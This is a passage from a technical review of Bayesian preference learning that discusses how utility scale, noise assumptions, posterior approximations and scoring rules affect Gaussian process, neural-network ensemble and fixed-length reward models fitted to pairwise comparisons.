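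The width of the uncertainty band depends on the prior even more directly. Suppose two temperatures have independent utilities under the prior, and Alice prefers the first. With $\sigma_k = 1$, the posterior mean of the gap is 1.13, and the central 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 3.17. With $\sigma_k = 10$, the mean is 11.3 and the interval is 0.4 to 31.7. Alice has only said which temperature she prefers, so the interval doesn't measure how strongly she prefers it.

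### Noisy answers and the ratio they determine

If Alice picks 20 over 18 on one day and 18 over 20 on the next, the noise-free model has no posterior, because no utility function fits both answers. Benavoli and Azzimonti therefore also describe a version with a normal link. Substituting $u = \sigma_k z$ into the Thurstone model, in which each item has noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, gives

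$$P(a \succ b \mid z) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma} \cdot \frac{z(a) - z(b)}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

The output scale and the noise enter only through the ratio $\sigma_k/\sigma$.

This ratio can be learned, unlike the output scale in the noise-free model. Suppose Alice compares the same two temperatures ten times, and their utilities are independent under the prior. If the ratio is 0, her answers are pure noise. The probability that she picks the first temperature all ten times is then 0.1%, compared with 9% for a ratio of 1 and 44% for a ratio of 10. The probability that she picks each temperature five times is 25%, 9% and 1% for the same three ratios. The more consistent her answers are, therefore, the higher the ratio they support.

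Consistent answers still put no upper limit on the ratio, so any limit must come from the prior. As the ratio grows, the probability of ten identical answers in favour of the first temperature rises towards 50% and levels off. Benavoli and Azzimonti prove more generally that, if the answers are consistent, the probit likelihood converges to the noise-free likelihood as the noise shrinks to zero. Unanimous comparisons similarly put no upper limit on the size of a Bradley–Terry gap.

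When each pair appears only once, evidence about noise has to come from conflicts between answers about similar items. These conflicts could mean that Alice answers carelessly or that her utility changes sharply from one degree to the next, so the estimate of the ratio depends on the lengthscale.

Benavoli and Azzimonti repeated their temperature example with noise. Two of the 19 answers were now wrong, with Alice picking 15 over 19 and 21 over 19. After 19 answers, the model again did not settle whether she preferred 20 or 18, but after 40 it gave the correct order a probability close to 1. They report that the model also performed well with four times as much noise.

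### Four conventions for the same model

Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani introduced Gaussian process preference learning in 2005 and kept the noise $\sigma$ in the formula. Later work usually fixes it, because one of the two quantities in the ratio can be set to any value. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, rescale the utilities so that $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma = 1$. Simpson and Gurevych (2019), in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, do the same and put a prior on the output scale. BoTorch, Meta's open-source library for Bayesian optimisation, fixes $\sigma$ itself at 1.

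| Convention | Noise on each item | Probability of choosing an item with a utility gap of $g$ | Output scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and Ghahramani | $\sigma$ | $\Phi(g/(\sqrt{2}\,\sigma))$ | Set by the kernel |
| Houlsby and colleagues | 0.71 | $\Phi(g)$ | Set by the kernel |
| Simpson and Gurevych | 0.71 | $\Phi(g)$ | $1/s$, with a gamma prior on $s$ |
| BoTorch | 1 | $\Phi(g/\sqrt{2})$ | Starts at 1, with a prior from 0.01 to 100 |

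All four describe the same family of models, but their utilities are in different units. A utility gap of 1 means Alice picks the better item 84% of the time under the second and third conventions, and 76% of the time under BoTorch's. An output scale of 1 in BoTorch therefore corresponds to 0.5 in the convention of Houlsby and colleagues. Anyone who copies a kernel setting or a fitted utility between programs with different conventions has to convert it.

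A comment in BoTorch's code describes the default output scale as "only a rule of thumb", meant to stop the choice probabilities from getting stuck near 0 or 1. The starting value is 1, which makes every choice probability between 0 and 1 equally likely for two items so different that their utilities are independent under the prior. At the lower end of the prior range, 0.01, 95% of such pairs would have choice probabilities between 42% and 58%. At the upper end, 100, the person would pick the same item more than nine times in ten for about 90% of such pairs. The range runs from people who answer almost at random to people who are almost perfectly consistent, and fitting the model to data can move the value within it. BoTorch does not fit the prior mean, a constant that cannot be estimated from comparisons.

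Simpson and Gurevych define $s$ as the inverse of the output scale, so a large $s$ means small utilities and hence noisy choices. They gave $s$ a gamma prior with parameters 1 and 100, which they chose by testing a grid of values on people's sushi preferences. They call the second parameter a scale, which would make the prior mean of $s$ 100 and the standard deviation of the utilities around 0.1. But their update equations use it as a rate, which makes the prior mean 0.01 and the standard deviation around 10. With noise of 0.71, a person's choices would be close to random under the first reading and almost always consistent under the second. Someone reusing these settings should treat the parameter as a rate, as the equations do.

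For a second task, ranking arguments by how convincing people found them, Simpson and Gurevych chose this parameter from three values by comparing accuracy on the training data. Accuracy measures only how often the model predicts the right winner, so it is a weak guide to the output scale, which mainly affects how confident the predictions are.

### One ranking, three levels of confidence

Suppose a model's posterior for the gap $u(20) - u(18)$ is normal, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The probability that 20 degrees has the higher utility is $\Phi(1/0.5)$, or 98%. To predict Alice's next choice, we have to add her noise. Under BoTorch's convention, the noise in the difference has variance 2, so the perceived gap has mean 1 and variance $0.5^2 + 2$. Now multiply every utility by a constant $m$ and leave the link alone. The probability that she picks 20 degrees becomes

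$$P(20 \succ 18) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{2 + 0.25\,m^2}}\right).$$

The table gives this probability for three multipliers. They correspond to multiplying the kernel's output scale by 0.09, 1 and 100, because the output scale is a variance. The last column shows the average log loss if Alice picks 20 degrees 75% of the time. Always predicting 50% would give a loss of 0.69.

| Multiplier $m$ | Gap (mean ± standard deviation) | Probability that 20 has the higher utility | Probability that Alice picks 20 | Log loss |
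|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 ± 0.15 | 98% | 58% | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 ± 0.5 | 98% | 75% | 0.56 |
| 10 | 10 ± 5 | 98% | 97% | 0.92 |

All three versions rank the temperatures in the same order with the same certainty. The first is underconfident about Alice's choices. The third is so overconfident that its predictions are worse than coin flips, even though it ranks her favourite temperature first. As $m$ grows, the noise becomes negligible, and the predicted choice probability approaches the 98% probability that 20 degrees is better.

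This can happen when a researcher fits the noise-free model, sets its output scale to 1 by convention, and then passes the utilities through a normal link to predict real choices. Nothing in the data supports the resulting probabilities. Mixing up two of the conventions above causes a smaller error of the same kind, with $m$ equal to $\sqrt{2}$ or its inverse. If the model is fitted to plenty of noisy answers, those answers would rule out multipliers of 0.3 and 10. If there are too few such answers, the researcher can collect some repeated choices and fit the single number $m$ to them, which would correct the probabilities without changing the ranking.

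On real data, too, a model can rank items well but predict probabilities poorly. Simpson and Gurevych predicted the sushi preferences of 5,000 people from ten comparisons per person. A separate Gaussian process for each person predicted 75% of test choices correctly, and a joint model of the whole crowd predicted 76%. The separate models recovered people's rankings better, with an average rank correlation of 0.60 against 0.54, but their log loss was worse, at 0.60 against 0.50. The models differ in more than their output scale, so this result does not establish that a wrong scale caused the higher loss.

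### Errors from approximating a skewed posterior

A model with the right ratio of output scale to noise can still give wrong probabilities if the software approximates the posterior badly. Alice's answers cut off one side of the distribution, sharply if she makes no mistakes and gradually if she makes some. The resulting posterior is lopsided, but the most common approximations replace it with a symmetric normal distribution.

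The simplest approximation to the posterior is the *Laplace approximation*, which BoTorch's preference model uses. It finds the posterior's peak and fits a normal distribution with the same peak and curvature. *Expectation propagation* replaces each comparison's likelihood with a normal factor and adjusts these factors in turn until the mean and variance match the posterior's as closely as possible. It takes longer but uses information from the whole distribution instead of just the peak.

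A single comparison shows how much this can matter. Suppose the utilities of two temperatures are independent under the prior, and Alice picks the first. If $\sigma_k/\sigma = 1$, the exact probability that the first has the higher utility is 75%, and the Laplace approximation gives 73%. If the ratio is 10, the exact probability rises to 97%, but the Laplace approximation still gives 73%. The posterior now peaks close to zero and has a long tail on one side, which the approximation misses. As a result, the approximation puts the average gap in utility at $0.34\sigma_k$, while the true average is $1.12\sigma_k$. Multiplying the utilities and the noise by the same constant would change none of these probabilities, so the error does not depend on the choice of unit.

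*A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2020) shows that combining a Gaussian process with the normal link gives an exact posterior. This posterior is a *skew Gaussian process*, a generalisation of the Gaussian process that allows distributions to lean to one side. They report that it outperforms Laplace and expectation propagation when a program chooses its own questions. Drawing from it is practical because each draw is the sum of a normal variable and a truncated normal one.

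Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2021), in *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes*, isolate the effect of the Laplace approximation. They computed the exact posterior and its Laplace approximation from the same seven noise-free comparisons, with the same kernel settings. At one of the points they plot, the approximation heavily underestimated the mean and missed part of the range of plausible values. They then used the Laplace version to choose four further questions. The skewness of the exact posterior reached −1.3 (a normal distribution has zero). From the second question on, the search based on the approximation went to the edge of the range, while the exact posterior indicated a location very near the true maximum. On six standard test functions, the exact method found better optima than the Laplace version under every rule for choosing questions, but each method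 fitted its own kernel settings in those tests, so the approximation was no longer the only difference.

Houlsby and colleagues measured how much information a program loses by choosing questions with an approximate posterior. Using a lengthy simulation as the reference, they found that the question chosen with the Laplace approximation provided 41.6% less information than the best available one, and the question chosen with expectation propagation provided 7.5% less. The data were medical classifications, not preferences, but they also show that their preference model is a classifier applied to differences in utility, so the same approximations apply to both. Benavoli and Azzimonti cite later work by Takeno and colleagues (2023), who found that sampling gave a more accurate posterior for preferences than Laplace, expectation propagation or variational approximations.

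These results are good evidence against the Laplace approximation, particularly for people who answer consistently, and weaker evidence against normal approximations in general. Simpson and Gurevych defend their normal approximation by pointing to its good record in classification and preference learning. It also allowed them to handle thousands of people and items, whereas the computation needed for the exact method grows with the cube of the number of data points.

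Overconfidence can also come from a wrong assumption about which answers share noise. Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated a house in which draughts disturb how each temperature feels. They drew one error for each temperature and then generated 80 comparisons from the disturbed utilities. If 19 degrees felt better than it should, every comparison involving 19 degrees contained the same error. The usual model assumes independent noise in each comparison, so it fitted the repeated error as part of Alice's utility. Its curve was wrong and its uncertainty band was too narrow. Changing the output scale or computing the posterior exactly would not have fixed this, but a model with one noise term per temperature did better.

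### Choosing the next question

People tire of answering questions, so researchers often use the model to choose which pair to ask about next. Only some of the rules for choosing a pair depend on the output scale. Benavoli and colleagues pair a new option with the best one found so far, and a rule scores each candidate by $d$, its utility minus that of the best option.

An *upper credible bound* rule picks the candidate whose 95% interval for $d$ has the highest upper end. *Thompson sampling* draws one utility function from the posterior and picks the candidate with the largest gap in that draw. Multiplying all utilities by $m$ multiplies every score by $m$ under both rules, so the choice stays the same. A rule that picks the candidate most likely to have a positive gap is also unaffected, because the multiplier does not change that probability.

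The information-gain rule that Houlsby and colleagues derived is sensitive to the multiplier. It scores a question by

$$h\big(\mathbb{E}[p]\big) - \mathbb{E}\big[h(p)\big], \qquad p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of a choice made with probability $p$, and the averages are over the posterior. The score is high when the model as a whole cannot predict the answer, but each utility function drawn from the posterior predicts it confidently. The link contains noise of fixed size, so a change in the size of the utilities changes how confident each draw is.

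For example, one candidate might have a gap with mean −2 and standard deviation 2, so it is probably worse than the current best but might be much better. A second might have a gap with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Their upper credible bounds are 1.92 and 0.98, and the first candidate has the higher bound under any multiplier $m$. The first also scores higher under the information-gain rule if $m = 1$, with 0.31 bits against 0.05, but if $m = 10$ it scores 0.59 bits and the second scores 0.72. When utilities are large, the noise hardly matters, so the most informative question is the one whose order is most uncertain. Answers are noisier when utilities are small, and the rule then favours the question with the widest range of possible gaps.

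Benavoli and colleagues also propose a rule that combines information gain with the probability that the person will pick the new option. This rule also depends on the scale, because both parts include the noise. The rules that are immune to a change in scale are immune only if the change comes after fitting. If a researcher changes the output scale before fitting noisy answers, the shape of the posterior also changes, and any of the rules may choose a different question. No rule is affected if the utilities and the noise change by the same factor.

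### When the person may answer "no difference"

So far Alice has had to pick one of the two temperatures. In 1956 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a model in which people report a preference only when the gap in utility exceeds a threshold $\delta$, the *just-noticeable difference*. If the gap is smaller in either direction, they report no difference. Benavoli and Azzimonti divide all utilities by $\delta$, which turns each answer into one of two statements:

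$$u(a) - u(b) > 1 \qquad \text{or} \qquad |u(a) - u(b)| \le 1.$$

The utilities that fit the answers no longer form a cone, because scaling them up far enough would violate any statement of the second kind, and scaling them down far enough would violate any statement of the first kind. The probability of the answers therefore depends on the output scale.

Suppose Alice prefers $a$ to $b$ and sees no difference between $c$ and $d$, and all four utilities are independent under the prior. The probability of both answers is about 12% if $\sigma_k = 1$, 3% if $\sigma_k = 10$, and 1% if $\sigma_k = 0.3$. The answers favour an output scale near 1, though two answers are weak evidence. If Alice had reported only clear preferences, very small output scales would become improbable but very large ones would not. Benavoli and Azzimonti call the output scale "weakly identifiable" in this model. The answers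 again determine a ratio, this time between the spread of the utilities and Alice's threshold, and contain no information about the size of the threshold in any outside unit.

In the temperature example, Alice now reported no difference between 15 and 19 degrees, or between 19 and 21, and gave a clear preference in each of the other 17 pairs. From these answers, the model predicted that she probably prefers 20 degrees to 18, which had been unclear when all 19 answers were strict preferences. After 40 answers, the model also gave a high probability that she could not tell 13 degrees from 18.

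Erarslan, Päiväkumpu and colleagues (2025), in *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, combine a threshold $\gamma$ with Thurstone's noise. The person reports a preference for $a$ with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{u(a) - u(b) - \gamma}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

and matching formulas cover the other two answers. Multiplying the utilities, the threshold and the noise by the same constant changes nothing. Erarslan and colleagues remove this freedom by fixing both the noise and the output scale, which they set to 10, and they learn the threshold from the data. Fixing the noise alone would have been enough. Fixing the output scale as well also settles the ratio between the two, and so builds in an assumption about how consistent the person is.

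They tested the method on seven standard functions with simulated answers. For randomly chosen pairs, between 10% and 34% of these answers would be "no difference". Learning the threshold gave better results on every function than setting it to zero. On one function, the model ranked 90% of random pairs correctly, up from 82%. The tests favour the method because the simulated people followed the same threshold model that it assumes. When the simulated people never reported "no difference", a rival method without a threshold found better optima.

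Erarslan and colleagues also tried the method on a machine that turns plant protein into a meat substitute. Three operators each made 30 batches and compared each batch with the previous one. Each operator reported "no difference" two to four times, and the learned thresholds were 0.02, 0.04 and 0.05. All three were satisfied with the final settings and failed to improve on them by hand. The thresholds can be compared across operators because the noise and output scale were the same for all three. Different values for those two constants would have produced different thresholds from the same answers.

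## Bayesian neural networks and ensembles fitted to a decision maker's choices

Many decisions involve trade-offs, such as choosing a car design when none is best on both crash safety and weight. Wang, Branke and Poloczek (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble*, use neural networks to model the utility of a person making such a decision. They report that Bayesian neural networks learn poorly from comparisons, and they attribute this to scale invariance.

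In their setting, an engineer picks a design, runs an expensive test and observes several outcomes $y$. A decision maker has an unknown utility $g(y)$, and the engineer wants the design whose outcomes have the highest utility. After each test, the engineer shows the decision maker two of the results observed so far, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and asks which is better. The decision maker is simulated and picks $y_1$ if $g(y_1) - g(y_2) + \varepsilon > 0$, where $\varepsilon$ is normal noise with a default standard deviation of 0.1. The engineer starts with only 10 or 20 comparisons, depending on the number of design variables.

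A Bayesian neural network usually has an independent normal prior on each weight. Wang and colleagues argue that comparisons give information only about the weights' relative values, so the weights should be strongly correlated in the posterior. They say an independent prior conflicts with this correlation, so the network needs far more data.

### Two weights

They first tested the argument on a model with two weights. The true utility was $x_1 + 2x_2$, the answers had no noise, and the model was $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ with a standard normal prior on each weight. They sampled from the posterior by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the slope of the posterior to choose each move. Any positive weights in the ratio 1:2 reproduce the true ranking, so they expected a correlation of 1 between $w_1$ and $w_2$. The posterior means were soon in about the right ratio, but the correlation was only 0.75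 after 20 comparisons, 0.85 after 40 and about 0.95 after 100. A maximum likelihood fit gave a ratio close to 1:2 after 20 comparisons.

These correlations do not show that the free scale did any harm. Write the weight vector as $w = rv$, where $r$ is its length and $v$ its direction. Independent normal weights with equal variances favour no direction, and their length is independent of their direction. Noise-free answers depend only on the direction, so

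$$p(r, v \mid D) \propto p(r)\,p(v) \quad \text{if } v \text{ fits every answer in } D, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The length and direction of the weight vector stay independent in the posterior, and the length keeps its prior distribution. If the answers determined the direction exactly, every draw would lie on one ray from the origin and the correlation between the weights would be 1, even though the weights were independent in the prior. A correlation below 1 therefore means that the direction is still uncertain.

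The correlation is also a poor measure of that doubt. Suppose the answers narrow the direction to an arc 17° wide, centred on the true direction. The correlation is then about 0.90. If we rescale every draw to length 1, which changes no predicted ranking, the correlation becomes almost −1, because a larger $w_1$ now requires a smaller $w_2$. The arc contains ratios $w_1/w_2$ from 0.33 to 0.70, and all of them fit the answers perfectly, so maximum likelihood gives no reason to prefer the true ratio, 0.5. It returns one ratio and no measure of doubt, so it is not a fair standard for judging the spread of a posterior.

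To work out what correlations to expect, we can start with the arc that remains after $n$ noise-free answers. If the differences between compared items point in all directions equally often, this arc is on average $360/(n+1)$ degrees wide.

| Comparisons | Average width of the remaining arc | Correlation for an arc of that width | Correlation reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17° | 0.90 | 0.75 |
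| 40 | 9° | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 4° | 0.995 | 0.95 |

The reported correlations are all lower than this. Chance could explain the value at 20 comparisons. But a correlation of 0.95 after 100 comparisons would need an arc about 12° wide, which would happen about 1% of the time.

A more likely explanation is that the model assumed noise that the answers did not have. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo follows the slope of the likelihood, but a noise-free likelihood is 1 for weights that fit the answers and 0 for weights that don't, so it has no slope to follow. Researchers therefore normally use a smooth link with noise of a fixed size. Wang and colleagues do not state which likelihood they used. A standard normal prior keeps the weight vector short, and with a smooth link, a short vector means the model treats every answer as largely random, so the answers rule out directions more slowly. The problem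 would then be the ratio of the prior's spread to the noise, the same ratio that matters for a Gaussian process.

Widening the prior would test this. It would leave the weights independent and restrict their scale even less, so it should not help if either of those were the problem. If the assumed noise were the problem, the correlations should rise towards those in the third column. Wang and colleagues varied only the number of comparisons.

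### A network with three layers

Their second test used a three-layer network with one input and a true utility of $\sqrt{x} + 0.42\sin(2x)$. Every weight and bias had a standard normal prior. After 100 random comparisons, the fit was poor and the distribution of the last layer's weights was almost the same as the prior. After 2,000 comparisons, the fit was good and the distribution was very different from the prior. Wang and colleagues take this as further evidence that scale invariance and the independent prior obstruct learning.

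The unmoved weights are weaker evidence than they seem. The last layer computes a weighted sum of the outputs of ten hidden units, so multiplying its ten weights by a constant multiplies every utility gap by the same constant. If the model treats answers as noise-free, the length of this ten-weight vector keeps its prior distribution after any number of comparisons, for the same reason as in the two-weight model. Since the ten units are interchangeable, the posterior average of each squared weight also stays at exactly 1. A correct posterior can therefore fit the answers well while its last-layer weights, plotted one at a time, look much like the prior. The movement at 2,000 comparisons, however, needs an explanation. The link may have contained noise, so that many consistent answers pushed the weights up, or the sampler may have stayed near one of the many equivalent orderings of the units.

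The free scale is only one possible explanation for the poor fit at 100 comparisons. Another is that the network has about 1,200 weights and biases, while 100 answers carry at most 100 bits of information. Wang and colleagues do not report how a Gaussian process or an ensemble did on the same 100 answers, so we can't tell whether any method would have fitted this curve.

Depth also changes what a prior on the weights implies about the utility. When all inputs are 1, the utility has a prior standard deviation of 1.4 in the two-weight linear model and about 20 in the three-layer network, because each layer of the network adds up many terms. If the noise in the link is the same, an identical prior on each weight therefore implies far more consistent choices under the network than under the linear model. The network's prior also makes some shapes of utility curve more probable than others, whatever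 their scale.

The sampler may have stopped too early. In a separate test, where the networks learned from measured values instead of comparisons, Wang and colleagues used 50 warm-up steps and kept 50 draws, very few for a network with thousands of weights. They don't report these settings for the comparison tests. The Bayesian network did about as well as an ensemble when it learned from measured values, which is the closest they have to a control. But a measured value carries much more information than one choice, and the networks in that test had four layers.

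Zhou and Biyik (2026) had more success with the same kind of sampler. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, they trained the hidden layers of a reward network by gradient descent and sampled only the last layer. At the start, they ran the sampler for 500 warm-up steps and 500 further steps. After 68 comparisons of simulated robot behaviour, this method performed about as well as the best one they tried. The answers to the comparisons were noisy, which limits the scale somewhat, and sampling one layer is much easier than sampling all of them. Still, multiplying the last layer by a constant multiplies all the rewards here too, and the sampler learned from fewer than 100 comparisons.

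### An ensemble with rescaled members

Wang and colleagues use an ensemble of eight networks instead of a posterior. They assume that utility never falls when an outcome improves, and build this into each network by passing its weights through the exponential function, which makes them all positive. This does not fully guarantee that utility never falls, because Swish, the function they apply at each hidden unit, decreases slightly as its input rises toward about −1.3.

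They train each network with the *hinge loss*. If the decision maker chose $y^{+}$ over $y^{-}$, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - \alpha\,(g(y^{+}) - g(y^{-}))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number that the network learns along with its weights. The loss on a comparison is zero once $\alpha$ times the gap reaches 1. The Bradley–Terry loss, by contrast, keeps falling as the gap grows. Training stops when the total loss reaches zero, or after 1,600 passes through the data. Only the product $\alpha g$ affects the loss, so the size of $g$ remains free, and each network ends up with a scale that depends partly on its random starting weights.

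Suppose two networks say that X is better than Y by 1, and a third says that Y is better than X by 20. The average gap favours Y by 6, although two of the three networks prefer X, because the third happens to use larger numbers. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues rescale each network $j$:

$$\tilde g_j(y) = \frac{g_j(y) - g_j^{\max}}{\sigma_j}.$$

Here $g_j^{\max}$ is the network's highest score among the results the decision maker has compared, and $\sigma_j$ measures the spread of its scores on those results. One network might score three results at 0, 1 and 3, and another at 10, 30 and 70. After rescaling, both sets of scores become −2.41, −1.60 and 0, so the large apparent difference between them disappears.

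Rescaling removes differences in shift and scale between networks, but not differences due to other monotone transformations. A third network that scored the same results at 0, 2.9 and 3 would rank them identically, yet its rescaled scores would be −2.16, −0.07 and 0. The ensemble would then show considerable uncertainty about the middle result, although every network ranks it second. Rescaling also sets the best compared result to zero in every network. If the networks agree on which result that is, the ensemble shows no uncertainty about its utility. This convention is convenient for a search that measures new designs against the current best, but the lack of uncertainty does not indicate how well the data determine that utility.

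To choose the next pair, the method computes the expected utility of the better of the two results, treating their utilities as independent. It can therefore treat the difference between two utilities as uncertain even when every member of the ensemble predicts the same difference. Wang and colleagues nevertheless found that when answers were noisy, ignoring the correlations between utilities usually worked better than keeping them. They suggest that the networks learn false correlations from noisy answers. Without noise, keeping the correlations worked equally well or occasionally better.

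### Confidence scores that reward certainty

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six simulated design problems, with 20 runs of each. Among the methods that learned a utility from compared outcomes, the ensemble found the best designs, except that a linear model did slightly better when the true utility was linear. The other methods included a Gaussian process and a monotonic Bayesian network fitted by *variational inference*, which searches for a simple distribution close to the posterior. The prior in this network had a weight of only 0.00001 relative to the hinge loss, so its results are weak evidence of how a full-strength prior behaves.

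They also measured how well each model predicted the decision maker's preferences from the initial 10 or 20 comparisons. The table gives their uncertainty score, where higher is meant to be better, and then the percentage of correct predictions.

| Problem | Gaussian process | Ensemble | Variational network |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTLZ2 | 0.622 / 90% | 0.924 / 92% | 0.855 / 90% |
| VLMOP3 | 0.625 / 86% | 0.915 / 92% | 0.731 / 84% |
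| ZDT1 | 0.674 / 92% | 0.951 / 96% | 0.911 / 94% |
| Vehicle safety | 0.630 / 82% | 0.863 / 86% | 0.848 / 86% |
| OSY | 0.640 / 82% | 0.878 / 88% | 0.886 / 88% |
| Car cab design | 0.658 / 84% | 0.951 / 96% | 0.911 / 94% |

The Gaussian process was not much less accurate. Wang and colleagues repeated each test 50 times, and every accuracy in the table is a multiple of 2%, as it would be if each repeat tested one pair. If so, the standard errors are about 3 to 5 percentage points, and most of the differences in accuracy on single problems could be due to chance. The differences in the uncertainty score are far too large to be due to chance.

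The score, however, does not measure the quality of the uncertainty. It is the average probability that the model gave to the right answer. Wang and colleagues describe it as a modified cross-entropy, but cross-entropy uses the logarithm of that probability, and leaving the logarithm out changes which predictions do best. Suppose that, on the available evidence, the first result has a 70% chance of being preferred. A model that gives it probability $q$ has an expected score of

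$$0.7q + 0.3(1 - q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.$$

The honest answer of 70% scores 0.58, and a false claim of 100% scores 0.70. The logarithmic score would give that claim an unlimited penalty. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. It would be 0.21 for the honest answer and 0.30 for the false claim. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) recommends the Brier score for reward models because it is *strictly proper*, meaning that only the true probability gets the best expected score.

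The ensemble appears to be overconfident, because its score is within one percentage point of its accuracy on all six problems. A model that always assigned probabilities of 0% or 100% would have a score equal to its accuracy, but a calibrated model would normally score lower than its accuracy. For example, a model that assigned 90% to its predicted choice in every pair and was right 90% of the time would score only 0.82. A calibrated model's score can equal its accuracy only if every predicted choice has a probability of 50% or 100%. The ensemble may have sorted pairs that cleanly, but it seems more likely that it assigned probabilities near 0% or 100% for most pairs, including many that it got wrong.

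The Gaussian process, by contrast, was probably underconfident. Its average score is 0.64 and its average accuracy 86%, which would imply a confidence of about 69% if its confidence were the same for every pair. A calibrated model with a constant confidence of 86% would have scored 0.76. Even so, much of the ensemble's lead comes from a score that rewards excessive confidence.

Wang and colleagues attribute the Gaussian process's poor score mainly to scale invariance, but they do not specify which probability they computed. A wrong scale after fitting cannot change the probability that one utility is higher than another, so it could explain the score only if they computed the probability of each choice. Those predictions can be underconfident when the scale is wrong, and fitting one multiplier to a few extra answers would show how much of the problem the scale explains. Errors in the Laplace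 approximation could also be responsible.

None of their experiments changes only the treatment of scale. They removed the monotonic constraint and the ensemble in turn, but never the rescaling. The full method did better than either reduced version, and the ensemble beat the Gaussian process even without the constraint. If the predicted probability is simply the share of networks that prefer the first result, rescaling doesn't affect it, because rescaling never changes which result a network prefers. Rescaling matters only when a method averages scores or computes their variance. The experiments are good evidence that the whole method finds good designs from few comparisons, but they don't test the diagnosis of scale invariance.

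### Weights of fixed length

Robotics researchers usually write the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars, and they had earlier dealt with the free scale by fixing the length of the weight vector. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) use each comparison to remove part of the space of possible rewards, and they choose the question expected to remove the most. A noise-free answer rules out weight vectors by their direction, whatever their length, so it gives no information about length.

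In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) learned rewards for Atari video games using a weight vector of fixed length. They trained a network to reduce each game screen to 64 features, then froze it. The reward was a weighted sum of these features. They sampled the 64 weights from the posterior, scaling each proposed weight vector to length 1. With all 66 pairwise rankings of 12 demonstrations of a game, they generated 100,000 draws on a laptop in about five minutes.

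They fixed the length to compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions, across the posterior. For each policy, they computed the average total reward over the draws and used the fifth percentile as a cautious lower bound. In the game Beam Rider, four policies had average rewards of 17.1, 22.7, 45.5 and 57.6, in the same order as their true scores. A policy that did nothing had an average of 102.5, because it survived for almost 100,000 steps and many draws gave a small reward for each step. Its lower bound of −1,557 showed that it was risky.

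Fixing the length does not avoid an assumption about noise. Brown and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry likelihood

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\, w \cdot (\Phi_a - \Phi_b)}},$$

where $\Phi_a$ is the sum of the features over demonstration $a$, and $\beta$ says how consistent the answers are. Only the product $\beta w$ matters, so fixing the length of $w$ removes the redundancy and leaves $\beta$ for the data to determine. But they fixed $\beta$ too, at 1 for the Atari games and at 50 for a set of small grid problems. With $\beta = 1$, a gap of 5.6 in total reward, the same as between the two weakest Beam Rider policies, implies that a person would pick the better one 99.6% of the time. Nothing in the method lets the answers correct this if it is wrong.

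Brown and colleagues also write that affine transformations, which combine a shift and a change of scale, do not affect the likelihood. With $\beta$ fixed, only the shift leaves the likelihood unchanged.

*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) describes a way to personalise language models that separates the scale of the reward from the noise in the answers. The reward weights are never negative and always sum to 1, which fixes their scale. A separate noise parameter, $\tau$, takes the place of $1/\beta$. The prior on $\tau$ puts 95% of the probability between about 0.28 and 14. Consistent answers can then lower $\tau$, and contradictory ones can raise it, without changing the sum of the weights.

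When there are many weights, an independent normal prior nearly fixes the length of the weight vector. With two standard normal weights, the average length is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.66. With 64, the average is 8.0 but the standard deviation is still only 0.7. If the method of Brown and colleagues can learn from 66 comparisons with 64 weights whose vector has a fixed length, independent normal weights with the same features and a matching $\beta$ should do almost as well. This is another reason to doubt that independence alone explains the results of Wang and colleagues.

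Fixing the length of the weight vectors also determines how much each possible reward function counts in an average. Suppose the posterior gives equal probability to two reward functions. Policy P earns 2 under the first and 0 under the second, while policy Q earns 0 and 1, so P has the higher average. If we multiply the second function by three, Q earns 0 and 3 and has the higher average. Noise-free comparisons do not determine which multiple to use. Setting every weight vector to length 1 does, but the choice depends on the units of the features, since multiplying a single feature by ten changes which reward functions have length 1. Rescaling each ensemble member by the spread of its rewards across the compared results is a similar convention, based on those results instead of the weights.

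More comparisons can reduce doubt about the direction of the weights, unlike doubt about their length. In the game Breakout, a policy with a true score of 401 had a lower bound of −370 because it broke bricks that none of the demonstrations had reached. A policy that never released the ball scored 0 but had a lower bound of 1. Brown and colleagues added one run of each policy to the ranking and sampled again, with the length of the weights still fixed at 1. The lower bound rose to 289 for the good policy and fell to −13.5 for the other.

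### Inference in a subspace

Sampling all the weights of a network is slow, so Zhou and Biyik work in a *subspace*, a small set of directions in which the weights may move together. Their reward network scores each moment of a simulated robot's behaviour, and each answer compares two 50-step segments. For a robot described by 17 numbers, the network has about 5,400 weights and biases, and a normal distribution over all of them would need a covariance matrix with 29 million entries.

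They start with eight comparisons and train the network on them for 420 steps. They discard the first 20 steps and keep every second set of weights after that, which gives 200 snapshots of the network during training. A singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in which a set of points varies, turns the snapshots into a matrix $A$ with up to 200 columns. They then write all the network's weights as

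$$\theta = Az + \theta_*,$$

where $\theta_*$ is the final snapshot and $z$ is a vector of 200 unknowns with a normal prior. The covariance matrix for $z$ has only 40,000 entries.

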